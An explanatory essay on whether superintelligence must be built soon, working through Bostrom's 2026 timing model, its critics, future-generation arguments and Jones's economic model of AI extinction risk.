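# Whether advanced AI must be built soon, or whether its timing and method can be chosen

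## State the claim and separate its parts

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth, whoever builds it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since old age and disease will otherwise kill everyone now alive.

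The two positions are closer than the slogans suggest, and much of the disagreement is about when and how to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and on anything like the present understanding of AI, a condition Lawfare quotes in full. Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually, after some very long delay. He does not recommend using it at the first opportunity whatever the danger. He would have developers move quickly until they have the capability, then be ready to slow down before they put it to full use, and he denies that his analysis supports any particular policy on its own.

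Many people do hold that advanced AI has to arrive soon because delay would be very costly or fatal. Call this the urgency claim.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Authors set different thresholds for both, and Bostrom declines to set precise ones because his argument does not depend on them.

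A large language model (LLM) is one way of building AI. Engineers take a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers, and train it to predict text, changing the numbers so that its guesses improve. This stage, called pretraining, is the slowest and most expensive part of the work, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Developers then usually train the model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results, until it can follow instructions, reason through problems and act on a computer. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on LLMs. Predicting text is still central to the method. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed tracking how intelligent its models were becoming by their perplexity, a measure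 of how well a model predicts text, which it called its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

Launch is the moment when someone puts superintelligence to full use. Bostrom concedes that there may be no such moment, since new capabilities could enter the economy gradually. But treating launch as a single event makes questions of timing easier to think about and separates having the capability from using it.

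A pause is a deliberate halt to some part of AI development or deployment, such as a ban on training new models or a decision to keep a finished system out of use for a year. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance, without necessarily halting them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says explicitly that pacing does not mean an end to model training. He wants companies to take enough time to align their models (to make them reliably do what people intend), and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He favours pacing but opposes a general pause.

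### Four forms of the urgency claim

People defend the urgency claim on four separate grounds, and they often slide from one to another in the course of a conversation.

The most direct argument for building advanced AI soon is that people miss its benefits each day it is delayed. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die daily of disease, ageing and other causes, so if superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, many people would die each day without it who could have been saved.

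A stronger ground is that civilisation faces problems which only superintelligence could solve. Few prominent people say this outright. Amodei (2026) comes close in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he recalls that he, a biologist by training, joined the field in 2014 because he had become convinced that AI would eventually be "the most effective way" to speed up the search for treatments. But "most effective" is much weaker than "only". If AI is merely the best tool for solving a problem, people can still work on the problem without it, more slowly, while they wait.

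Another worry is that the chance to build advanced AI may not return. Among the ways a pause could go wrong, Bostrom lists the possibility that a halt meant to be brief might become a "de facto permaban". The people who chose to wait would then have decided for everyone after them.

The last ground is that a rival will build it anyway. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that US President Donald Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". On this view, American restraint would let China win. O'Sullivan, a critic of the whole debate, objects in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that companies and governments use this reasoning to rule out any real pause before anyone has discussed one. That is a fair objection to how people use the argument, but it does not settle whether the rival exists or how close behind it is.

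The four are worth keeping apart because different facts would defeat them. If medical researchers found an effective treatment for ageing without superintelligence, the daily loss would shrink, and Bostrom accepts that the best launch date could then be considerably later. But the race with China would continue. A reliable agreement between the United States and China would end the race but would not prevent any of the 170,000 daily deaths.

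### The date question and the method question

There are two questions about each of these arguments. The date question is whether the argument requires advanced AI by a particular time. The method question is whether it requires AI built from large language models.

Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient weighing a dangerous operation against a disease that will otherwise kill them. He mentions that such a patient has to consider, among other things, whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. The comparison fits both questions, because the patient must decide how soon to have the operation and which surgeon should perform it.

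Some invented numbers show how the best time to operate depends on how quickly the disease kills. Suppose the untreated disease kills 2 percent of patients each month. The surgeon who is free today loses 20 of every 100 patients on the operating table, so a patient who goes ahead today has an 80 percent chance of surviving. A better surgeon, free in three months, loses 5 of every 100. A patient who waits must first live through the three months (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94 percent) and then survive the operation (95 percent), for a total chance of about 89 percent, so waiting is better. If the disease instead kills 10 percent a month, the chance of surviving the wait falls to about 73 percent and the total to about 69 percent, so the patient should take the surgeon who is free today. The two choices are equally good when the disease kills roughly 5.6 percent a month.

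The patient needs the operation equally badly in both versions. The right date depends on how fast the disease kills compared with how much safer waiting makes the operation. If no better surgeon were coming and the first one were not improving, there would be no reason to wait at either death rate.

On the method question, if both surgeons are free today, the patient should choose the one who loses 5 in 100 patients, however urgent the case. Urgency is a reason to accept the worse surgeon only when nobody better can operate in time.

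The comparison with surgery is limited because a patient accepts a risk only for themselves, whereas launching advanced AI exposes everyone to it, including people who are in no hurry. Bostrom himself expects the old and the sick to prefer earlier dates than the young and secure. Unlike a failed operation, a failed launch could also prevent later generations from being born.

Put to the four grounds, the two questions give these answers:

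| Ground for urgency | Does it require a date? | Does it require LLMs? |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits lost each day | It sets no deadline. Each day has a cost, to be weighed against any danger that waiting removes. | Only if they offer the best balance of speed and risk |
| Problems only superintelligence can solve | Only if the problem has a deadline of its own | Only if nothing else could be ready by that deadline |
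| A chance that may not return | Yes, some time before the chance closes, if it will close | Only if nothing else could be ready before then |
| A rival who will build it anyway | Yes, but a movable one: before the rival, whenever that is | Only if nothing else is fast enough to keep ahead |

The case for building advanced AI with LLMs rests mainly on speed. Someone dying of cancer needs a cure soon, whatever kind of machine finds it. So a person who insists on the present method is usually assuming that advanced AI must be built soon, often without having argued for it. If the date can be moved, the case for the method loses most of its force.

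The goal is older than the method. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, whose paper *AI as Social Technology* is the subject of Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, trace today's sweeping visions of AI to science fiction of the 1990s, written decades before LLMs became the prevailing technology. People have also proposed quite different routes to superintelligence. A reference entry on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the discussion forum LessWrong, lists scanning and simulating a whole human brain, linking brains directly to computers, and enhancing people biologically. None of this shows that another route would work, or work soon. O'Sullivan adds, however, that money and researchers have gone to scaling up LLMs while other approaches were left short of both, so the LLM's lead may partly reflect where the money went.

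### Where things stood in late 2026

According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, systems built on LLMs had gone within four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He thought progress had become "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, chiefly because AI was helping to build its own successors. Yet the heads of leading laboratories were asking for a slower pace. Amodei proposed one in September, and The New Indian Express lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google's parent company Alphabet and Elon Musk of xAI among those who backed the proposal. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the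 company's president, Greg Brockman, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and also asked for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It was less clear whether development was slowing in practice. Earlier that month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

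### The commonest error

The mistake to watch for is to prove that superintelligence would be valuable and then conclude that it must come soon and by the present route. Written out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Superintelligence could cure diseases, prevent wars and make everyone far better off.
2. So people should build it as soon as they can.
3. LLMs are further along than anything else.
4. So people should scale up LLMs as fast as they can.

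Someone can accept line 1 and still reject line 2, because the benefits in line 1 come from a superintelligence that works as its makers hope, and an early one may be less likely to do so. Getting from line 1 to line 2 requires showing that waiting would do more harm than it prevents. Getting from line 3 to line 4 requires showing that no other method could deliver the same benefits in the time available and at a lower risk. Either might be true, but evidence about the benefits isn't enough to establish them, and each needs its own evidence.

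The patient's choice illustrates this. Suppose a successful operation adds 20 years of life, and ignore the three months of waiting, which hardly affect the totals. With the slower disease, operating today is worth 16 expected years (80 percent of 20) and waiting is worth about 17.9. If success added 200 years instead, operating today would be worth 160 and waiting about 179. Waiting would still be better, by ten times as many years. With the faster disease, the larger benefit would likewise strengthen the case for operating at once. Bostrom finds something similar in his far more detailed model, where even a life thousands of times better after a launch would not make an immediate launch the best choice in every case.

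A subtler version of the error is to compare launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom's first calculation makes this comparison, and launching now is the better option even when the chance of catastrophe is very high. He then allows for a later launch, because people may be able to wait until it is safer. The first calculation therefore shows that superintelligence may be worth a large risk at some point, but not whether to take that risk this decade.

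Opponents of AI can make the same mistake in reverse, by showing that superintelligence built with present methods would be fatal and concluding that nobody should ever build it by any method. Yudkowsky and Soares's sentence doesn't support that conclusion, because it is conditional. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) also presents their warning as conditional on AI companies continuing along their current path.

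Amodei shows that one can accept most of the premises behind the urgency claim without concluding that speed is best. He expects enormous benefits from AI, says that authoritarian states must not build it first, and calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He also has a personal reason to see delay as harmful, since his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He still concludes that the industry should "slow down enough" to get through the next period safely, and he has long held that the question is how to build AI as well as whether to build it.

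## Count the cost of delay for people alive today

Of the four grounds for urgency, the daily loss of life is the easiest to quantify. Bostrom tried to do so in a February 2026 paper, where he asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for the sake of people who will otherwise die. The paper dismayed some readers who knew him for warning that AI could drive humanity extinct, though he had not withdrawn that warning.

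In his calculations, he takes a person-affecting view, judging a choice only by its effects on people who already exist. The impersonal view would also count everyone who might be born later. His aim is to give people alive now as many further years as possible, on average.

### Launch now or never

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. He supposes that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. About 7 in every 10,000 such people die each year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 divided by 0.0007).

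Now suppose that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once with probability x. Launching today gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 further years, and never launching gives them 40. Launching therefore raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. At a 90 percent risk, for instance, launching gives an average of 140 years. Nearly everybody who took that gamble would die immediately, but a one-in-ten chance of 1,400 years pulls the average up.

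The highest worthwhile risk depends on how much people would gain from a launch. If doctors still could not stop ageing afterwards and people gained only 20 years, the average would rise from 40 to 60 years and the cut-off would be 33 percent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the cut-off would be 67 percent.

The 97 percent figure is the level of risk at which a launch stops raising average life expectancy, in a model that leaves out nearly everything else, including the option of waiting. People who quote the figure tend to present it as a risk that Bostrom finds acceptable, which he has denied.

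### Launch now or later

Bostrom's timing model adds that option. It uses two hazard rates, which here are a living person's chance of dying per year. The rate is m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5 percent, before a launch and m₁ = 1/1,400, or about 0.07 percent, after a successful one.

The catastrophe probability starts at p₀ and falls as researchers make the system safer. If their work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, the risk after t years is

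p(t) = p₀ · e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g).

With safety progress of 10 percent a year, r is about 0.105. A risk of 50 percent falls to 45 percent after one year and to 40.5 percent after two. The average number of years that people have left, if the launch comes at time t, is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

The first term is the time people live while they wait. The second multiplies the share of people still alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that success brings. Setting the slope of E(t) to zero gives the best delay:

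t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

The formula is easier to understand as a yearly decision. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and another year of safety work would remove about 5 percentage points of it. During that year 2.5 percent of people die. Each would have had an even chance of a very long life, so the loss from their deaths is equivalent to 1.25 points, and waiting is clearly better. Once the risk is down to 10 percent, another year removes only 1 point, while the loss from deaths is 2.25 points (2.5 percent of people, each with a 90 percent chance of a very long life), so it is better to launch. The gain and loss are equal when the risk is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), or about 19 percent, so at this rate of progress it is best to wait until the risk falls to that level and then launch.

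With a starting risk of 20 percent, the expression in brackets is 0.2 × 0.1304 / 0.0243, or about 1.07. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by 0.105 gives 0.67 years, or about eight months. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the expression is 2.68, its logarithm is 0.99, and the result is 9.4 years.

On Bostrom's assumptions, rushing a dangerous launch does far more harm than delaying a fairly safe one. When the starting risk is 20 percent, the formula for E(t) gives 1,120 further expected years for an immediate launch, 1,121 for a launch after eight months and 1,094 for a launch after five years. The eight-month figure is therefore less exact than it sounds, since launching more than four years later lowers the expected years by only about 2 percent. Timing matters much more when the starting risk is 50 percent, because an immediate launch gives 700 years and a launch after 9.4 years gives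 about 910.

The best delay also depends on how fast the risk falls. The delays below are Bostrom's, and the second column follows from his formula.

| Fall in risk per year | Launch once the risk is below | Best delay from a 20% risk | Best delay from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

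When safety research progresses quickly, the model favours a short delay because the work is soon done. It also favours a short delay when progress is very slow. If a year of work removes only 1% of the risk, people die of other causes faster than the risk falls, so the model favours launching at once even with a 50% chance of killing everyone. Anyone who uses this model to argue for an immediate launch at high risk is therefore relying on a pessimistic claim about safety research, and should defend it.

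### What moves the date

Bostrom varies the assumptions about what people value. The figures below all assume safety progress of 10 percent a year.

| What people value | Best delay from a 20% risk | Best delay from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life, all counted equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count 3% less per year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years |
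| The same again, with moderate aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting means giving less weight to a year of life merely because it comes later. At 3 percent, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. The 1,400-year prize then shrinks to the equivalent of about 33 years, while the 40 years that people already have shrink only to about 18. With less to gain, people have less reason to hurry. The same discounting lowers the now-or-never cut-off from 97 percent to about 44 percent, so the 97 percent figure, the most quoted in the debate, depends heavily on treating a distant year of life as equal to one today.

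If life would be better after the launch, the best launch date is earlier, because each year of waiting also postpones that improvement. A higher discount rate can then shorten the best delay instead of lengthening it. When life after the launch is twice as good and the starting risk is 50 percent, the best delay is 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5 percent but 5.7 years at 5 percent, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

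As with the heart patient, a larger benefit justifies only a limited amount of hurry. In the basic model, raising life expectancy after the launch from 1,400 years to a million would raise the risk threshold for launching only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent, because the loss from a botched launch and the loss from dying beforehand would grow in the same proportion.

Risk aversion favors a later launch. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom accounts for this by giving each extra year less value the more years a person already has, and he bases the strength of the effect on studies of how people value their health. At his middle setting, doubling a person's remaining years multiplies their value by only about 1.7, so the coin toss is a bad bet. Including risk aversion adds only a year or two to the delays in the table.

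All this treats humanity as one average person, but the old and the young differ widely. Suppose an older person can expect to live 8 more years and a younger one 60, and each faces a constant yearly risk of death that matches. If safety progress cuts the risk of a launch by 10 percent a year, the older person does best to accept a launch at any risk below 54 percent, while the younger should wait until the risk falls to 13 percent. If the risk today were 50 percent, the older person would want the launch now and the younger would want it in almost 13 years.

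Bostrom argues that this conflict strengthens the case for speed. Many policy analysts give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, which philosophers call prioritarianism. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain from a gamble on superintelligence, and the old and ill may not live to take a safer gamble later. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years shorter in the poorest countries than in the richest. The poorest countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in remaining years but does not close it.

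One objection is that a person who reaches 70 has had a full life, and that a child's death is worse than an old person's. Bostrom acknowledges that this view favours waiting, because an early launch mostly endangers people who have not yet lived that long. He rejects it, suspecting that people undervalue late life because it now comes with illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month out of a year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it does not show that they would put their grandchildren at risk to do so. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, since the young also care about their parents and grandparents.

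### Check the death rate

Bostrom opens his argument with 170,000 deaths a day, but the model uses a death rate more than three times as high. That daily figure is about 62 million deaths a year, or 0.75 percent of a world population of about 8.2 billion. The model's rate of 2.5 percent would mean about 205 million deaths a year.

The difference arises because Bostrom assumed a constant yearly risk of death, which has to be 2.5 percent to leave people 40 years on average. In reality, most people alive today are young or middle-aged, so relatively few will die this year and many more will die some decades from now. The 40-year average is the right figure for choosing between launching now and never launching, but someone deciding whether to wait one more year needs to know how many people will die in that year.

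The calculation that follows is not Bostrom's. Put 0.75 percent into his formula, keep safety progress at 10 percent a year, and the risk below which an immediate launch is best falls from about 19 percent to about 6 percent:

(0.0075 − 0.0007) / (0.0075 + 0.1054) ≈ 0.06.

The best delay grows from eight months to about 11 years if the starting risk is 20 percent, and from nine years to about 20 years if it is 50 percent.

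These longer delays are somewhat too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, and the calculation should use the rate at launch. If that rate were 1.2 percent, the threshold would be just under 10 percent and the best delay from a 20 percent risk would be about seven years, still ten times Bostrom's figure. The correction leaves his reasoning intact but changes the answer for roughly the first decade, the period that people arguing over a pause care about most.

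Any count of the deaths from delaying advanced AI should include the deaths a delay might prevent, which people often leave out. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people would die during a one-year pause. Each percentage point of catastrophe probability equals 82 million expected deaths among people now alive. Even if an immediate launch would have saved all 62 million, a one-year pause would therefore prevent more deaths than it allowed if it lowered the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. People can reasonably disagree about whether a pause would lower the risk by that much, and it could also raise it.

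### What the critics say

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the analysis never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's people should agree before anyone takes such a step. Bostrom answers a similar complaint by saying that the patient in the surgery comparison presumably still makes the final decision, and that working out the odds can help whoever has to decide. He adds that the outcome will probably depend on far from ideal processes in any case.

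The answer shows that his calculation is compatible with asking for consent, but not that anyone may go ahead without it. A patient can refuse an operation that would raise their life expectancy, but if 60 percent of people vote for a launch, the other 40 percent cannot opt out.

Häggström also doubts that the model captures what people want. He expects that the average person would think it mad to accept even a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone in 2030 in return for a life of 1,000 years. He cites no survey, but his guess is plausible. Bostrom notes that people's stated preferences can differ from their interests, because they may misjudge the risks, care about others or give the answer that sounds respectable. Häggström anticipates this kind of defence and calls it a form of paternalism, which he does not favour when everyone might die. If people do care about their descendants or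 humanity's survival, a person-affecting view could count those preferences, because existing people hold them. Bostrom's formulas include only the length and quality of people's lives, so they leave these preferences out.

In the discussion of his paper, Bostrom says he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered and regards it as one part of a more complex position. Häggström thinks this looks like a way to promote a reckless policy while keeping the option of disowning it. Bostrom accepts that people may well quote the paper carelessly.

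Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the catastrophe probability can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. If so, the now-or-never calculation gives the same result for a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everybody and a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and extend the lives of the rest to 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second proposal monstrous, but the reader argues that the first may be worse, because under the second some people survive to have children.

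Bostrom replies that his later models include more of the relevant factors. He also suggests that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

These are fair distinctions, but they don't solve the problem. The later models also end in a launch that carries some risk, about 19 percent in the basic case with 10 percent progress. For anyone counting only expected years of life, that is equivalent to a launch certain to kill 19 percent of humanity. And a company that puts superintelligence to full use, knowing the odds, is doing more than letting technology advance. Anyone who relies on the model has to explain why it is permissible to impose a risk on people without their agreement but not to kill the same expected number outright,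 because the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

Bostrom's model also has no term for outcomes worse than death, and it always gives life after a successful launch a positive value. Several readers point out that a launch could leave people alive but at the mercy of whoever controls the machines, and that counting only years of life would rate 1,400 years of servitude as a complete success.

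Another objection, raised by one reader, is that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to slow ageing without superintelligence, although he models safety progress in great detail. He does consider what would follow from such a breakthrough. He writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years' time, and that this delay would cause no more extra deaths than a wait of under 10 years would at present death rates.

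This gap matters because the result is very sensitive to the death rate. Halving the model's 2.5 percent rate would lower the threshold for launching from about 19 to 10 percent and, at a starting risk of 20 percent, lengthen the best delay from eight months to six and a half years. Bostrom observes that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far and that expensive treatments might take a long time to reach most of the world, but he gives no figure. He also hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which he takes as a reason to hold any pause as late as possible. Since no one has made an estimate, it is fair to treat his delays as applying only if medicine does not improve much without superintelligence.

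Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, reject the idea that we must either gamble on superintelligence now or lose its benefits for good. They agree that more people would die during a delay if superintelligence worked, but they expect it to kill the people it was supposed to save. For the sick and dying, they recommend ordinary medical research, helped by narrow AI built for the purpose, and brain preservation, which protects a person's brain after the heart stops in the hope that later medicine can revive them. They argue that an AI capable of offering immortality could almost certainly restore someone from a well-preserved brain. As far as they know, nobody has asked the dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

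Whether preservation gives a dying person better odds depends on how dangerous a launch would be. Suppose a launch today carries a 50 percent risk of disaster and a launch some decades from now would carry 5 percent. Launching today gives the dying person a 50 percent chance. Preservation gives them 95 percent of the chance that it works, so it is better only if it works more than about 53 percent of the time. If a launch today carried a 95 percent risk, preservation would need to work only about 5 percent of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as close to certain, so even a poor method of preservation looks good to them. Someone who puts today's risk at 20 percent would need the method to work about 84 percent of the time, and nobody has yet revived a preserved human brain.

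Bostrom thinks there is at least a somewhat decent chance that existing technology already preserves people well enough, and has done so for decades. He doubts that people would use it, since hardly anyone has signed up and the prospect of a long break from their own lives puts people off. Preservation may therefore be worth having for someone who is dying, but it would do little to lower the world's effective death rate until large numbers of people chose it.

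### The date and the method

Bostrom's model gives a level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile, rather than a deadline. The launch date depends on when the risk falls to that level. Anyone using the model to argue for a launch by 2030 has to supply the probability of catastrophe, the speed at which safety work is reducing it, and the death rate by then. Nobody has measured the first two, and the third alone can move the date by a decade. The basic model assumes that someone could launch a system today, so "launch at once" means as soon as a system exists. Bostrom's advice to move quickly and then be ready to slow down comes from later versions, which add a period of development and safety tests.

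The model doesn't assume a particular kind of machine either. Large language models, like any other method, would enter the calculation only through when they would be ready, how much risk they would carry and how fast that risk would fall. A safer method could therefore be the better choice even if it arrived later. Suppose an LLM-based superintelligence were ready today with a 20 percent risk, falling by 10 percent a year, and a different design would carry a 5 percent risk. With Bostrom's death rate, people now alive would do better to wait for the different design as long as it arrived within about seven years. With the actual death rate of 0.75 percent, they could wait about thirteen years.

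## Add future generations and economic growth to the count

Bostrom's 2026 model counts only people already alive. The impersonal view also counts everyone who would never be born if the launch failed, which moves the best launch date by decades.

### Astronomical waste

More than twenty years earlier, Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, had estimated what humanity loses by developing slowly. He supposed that an advanced civilisation could spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own. If each of its roughly 10¹³ stars supported 10 billion people, about 10²³ people could live there at once. If each lived for a century, every second of delay would mean more than 10 trillion fewer lives. If the people were computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

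Bostrom concluded from these numbers that lowering the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though they make the loss from delay look far greater than 170,000 deaths a day. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades removes a tiny share of the future, while extinction removes all of it. If the good future would last a billion years, waiting 10 million years would lose 1 percent of it, the same expected loss as adding one percentage point to the risk of extinction. Bostrom therefore values a one-point cut in that risk at more than 10 million years of delay. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one part in a billion.

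The argument assumes that the value of future lives can be added together and that a life counts for about as much whenever it is lived. Bostrom thinks it holds under some discounting, but it fails at the 3 percent a year used in the last section, because lives a million years away then count for effectively nothing, however many there are. He also made an exception for people who hold the person-affecting view. They have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people now alive will die of old age first, a trade-off his 2026 model quantifies.

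### Launch risk against the risk of waiting

A very long delay is safe only if nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. A simple timing model includes that danger as a background extinction risk of h per year. The launch risk starts at p₀ and falls at rate r, as before. A failed launch ends humanity, and a successful one is assumed to end the background risk for good. The chance that humanity comes through if it launches at time t is then

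W(t) = e^(−ht) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt)).

Suppose the launch risk has fallen to p. Waiting another year removes about r × p of it. The wait also carries a chance h of extinction, which matters only in the cases where the launch would have succeeded, so it costs h × (1 − p). The gain and the cost are equal when

p = h / (h + r).

Humanity should wait until the launch risk falls to that level and then launch. The wait lasts (1/r) · ln[p₀(h + r)/h] years.

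In the earlier example, the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, so r is about 0.105. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, the threshold is 0.001/0.106, or about 0.9 percent, and reaching it takes 29 years. With a background risk of 1 percent a year, the threshold is 8.7 percent and reaching it takes about 8 years. These are illustrative calculations, not published estimates. The top row of the table repeats Bostrom's result for comparison.

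| What a year of waiting costs | Launch once the risk is below | Best delay from a 20% risk | Best delay from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of living people die | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 1% chance of extinction | 8.7% | 8 years | 17 years |
| 0.1% chance of extinction | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |

The two models have almost the same formula. Bostrom's answer is eight months because he counts each death during the wait as a loss, while the impersonal version counts only the risk of human extinction. At the present rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during a 29-year wait, but humanity's chance of survival would rise from 80 to 96 percent. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could reasonably refuse to wait that long.

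The case for a long wait also depends on a low background risk. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year, even a century's wait leaves humanity with a 90 percent chance of survival, which is better than launching now, but at 1 percent a year, a wait of 29 years lowers the chance to 74 percent, which is worse than launching now. Since any constant background risk eventually destroys humanity, in the model, waiting forever is never the best choice, however dangerous the launch.

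Superintelligence might not end the background risk. If a successful launch only halved it, there would be less to gain from launching, and the best delay at 0.1 percent would grow from 29 years to about 36.

The earlier example compared an LLM-based system with a 20 percent risk to a safer design with a 5 percent risk. With a background risk of 0.1 percent, the safer design is worth waiting for if it arrives within about 13 years. By then, the LLM-based system's risk would also have fallen to 5 percent, assuming the risk of both designs falls by 10 percent a year.

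### How large the background risk is

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) compares the risk that waiting removes with the risk it adds, using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or an equally permanent loss) at about 1 in 10,000 per century from all natural causes together, and at about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Adding natural pandemics brings the total to roughly 0.003 percent a year. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50 percent risk and that each year of alignment research removes about one percentage point. That reduction is some 300 times the yearly risk from waiting. If those were the only dangers, he writes, humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without much added risk. In the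 timing model, a background risk of 0.003 percent a year and a starting AI risk of 20 percent give a wait of about 62 years.

New technologies are a much larger danger. Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and he gives two broad groups of other man-made risks 1 in 30 and 1 in 50. Together they come to about 8 percent, close to the 10 percent he gives AI. Spread evenly over the century, that is a little under 0.1 percent a year, which brings the wait back to about 30 years.

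The danger would probably not be spread evenly, since much of it would arrive with particular inventions. The impersonal view's best argument for hurrying is that if superintelligence came first, humanity would face the risk from AI but could then use AI to get through the other risks, whereas it would have to face them all in turn if superintelligence came last. McAleese objects that hurrying superintelligence also leaves less time to make it safe, which could cancel the benefit. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy called differential technological development, though he concedes that it needs a lot of coordination.

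These figures are all individual judgements, and McAleese calls his own very uncertain. They still show that an impersonal argument for launching this decade works only if the background risk is far above Ord's estimates or safety research has nearly stopped making progress.

Governments may have their own reasons to launch earlier. A government that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war, and cares only about that risk, would accept a launch risk of 8.7 percent. For humanity as a whole, facing a background risk of 0.1 percent, the right threshold is about a ninth as high.

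### Economic growth as the prize

Superintelligence could also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the working-paper version of an article published in 2024, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk that would justify. He imagines a planner who wants to maximise everyone's total wellbeing and chooses how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of running it raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone.

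Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's annual consumption. A 1 percent chance of losing it is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, which the planner accepts in return for 10 percent growth. As people grow richer, though, a year of life becomes worth more to them relative to their consumption, and the planner stops the AI once that ratio reaches ten. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, it would be as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption from the outset, and the planner would never switch the AI on.

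How long the planner runs the AI depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and the planner runs the AI for 40 years, accepting a 33 percent risk of extinction to make people 55 times richer. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much wellbeing as the one before, and the planner stops after 4.5 years, accepting a 4 percent risk to make people 57 percent richer.

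With γ at 2, even infinite wealth would raise a person's wellbeing by only a sixth above today's level, because consumption can improve a life only up to a limit. Jones uses a second model to find the largest one-off extinction risk worth taking. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives his cut-offs.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
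|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

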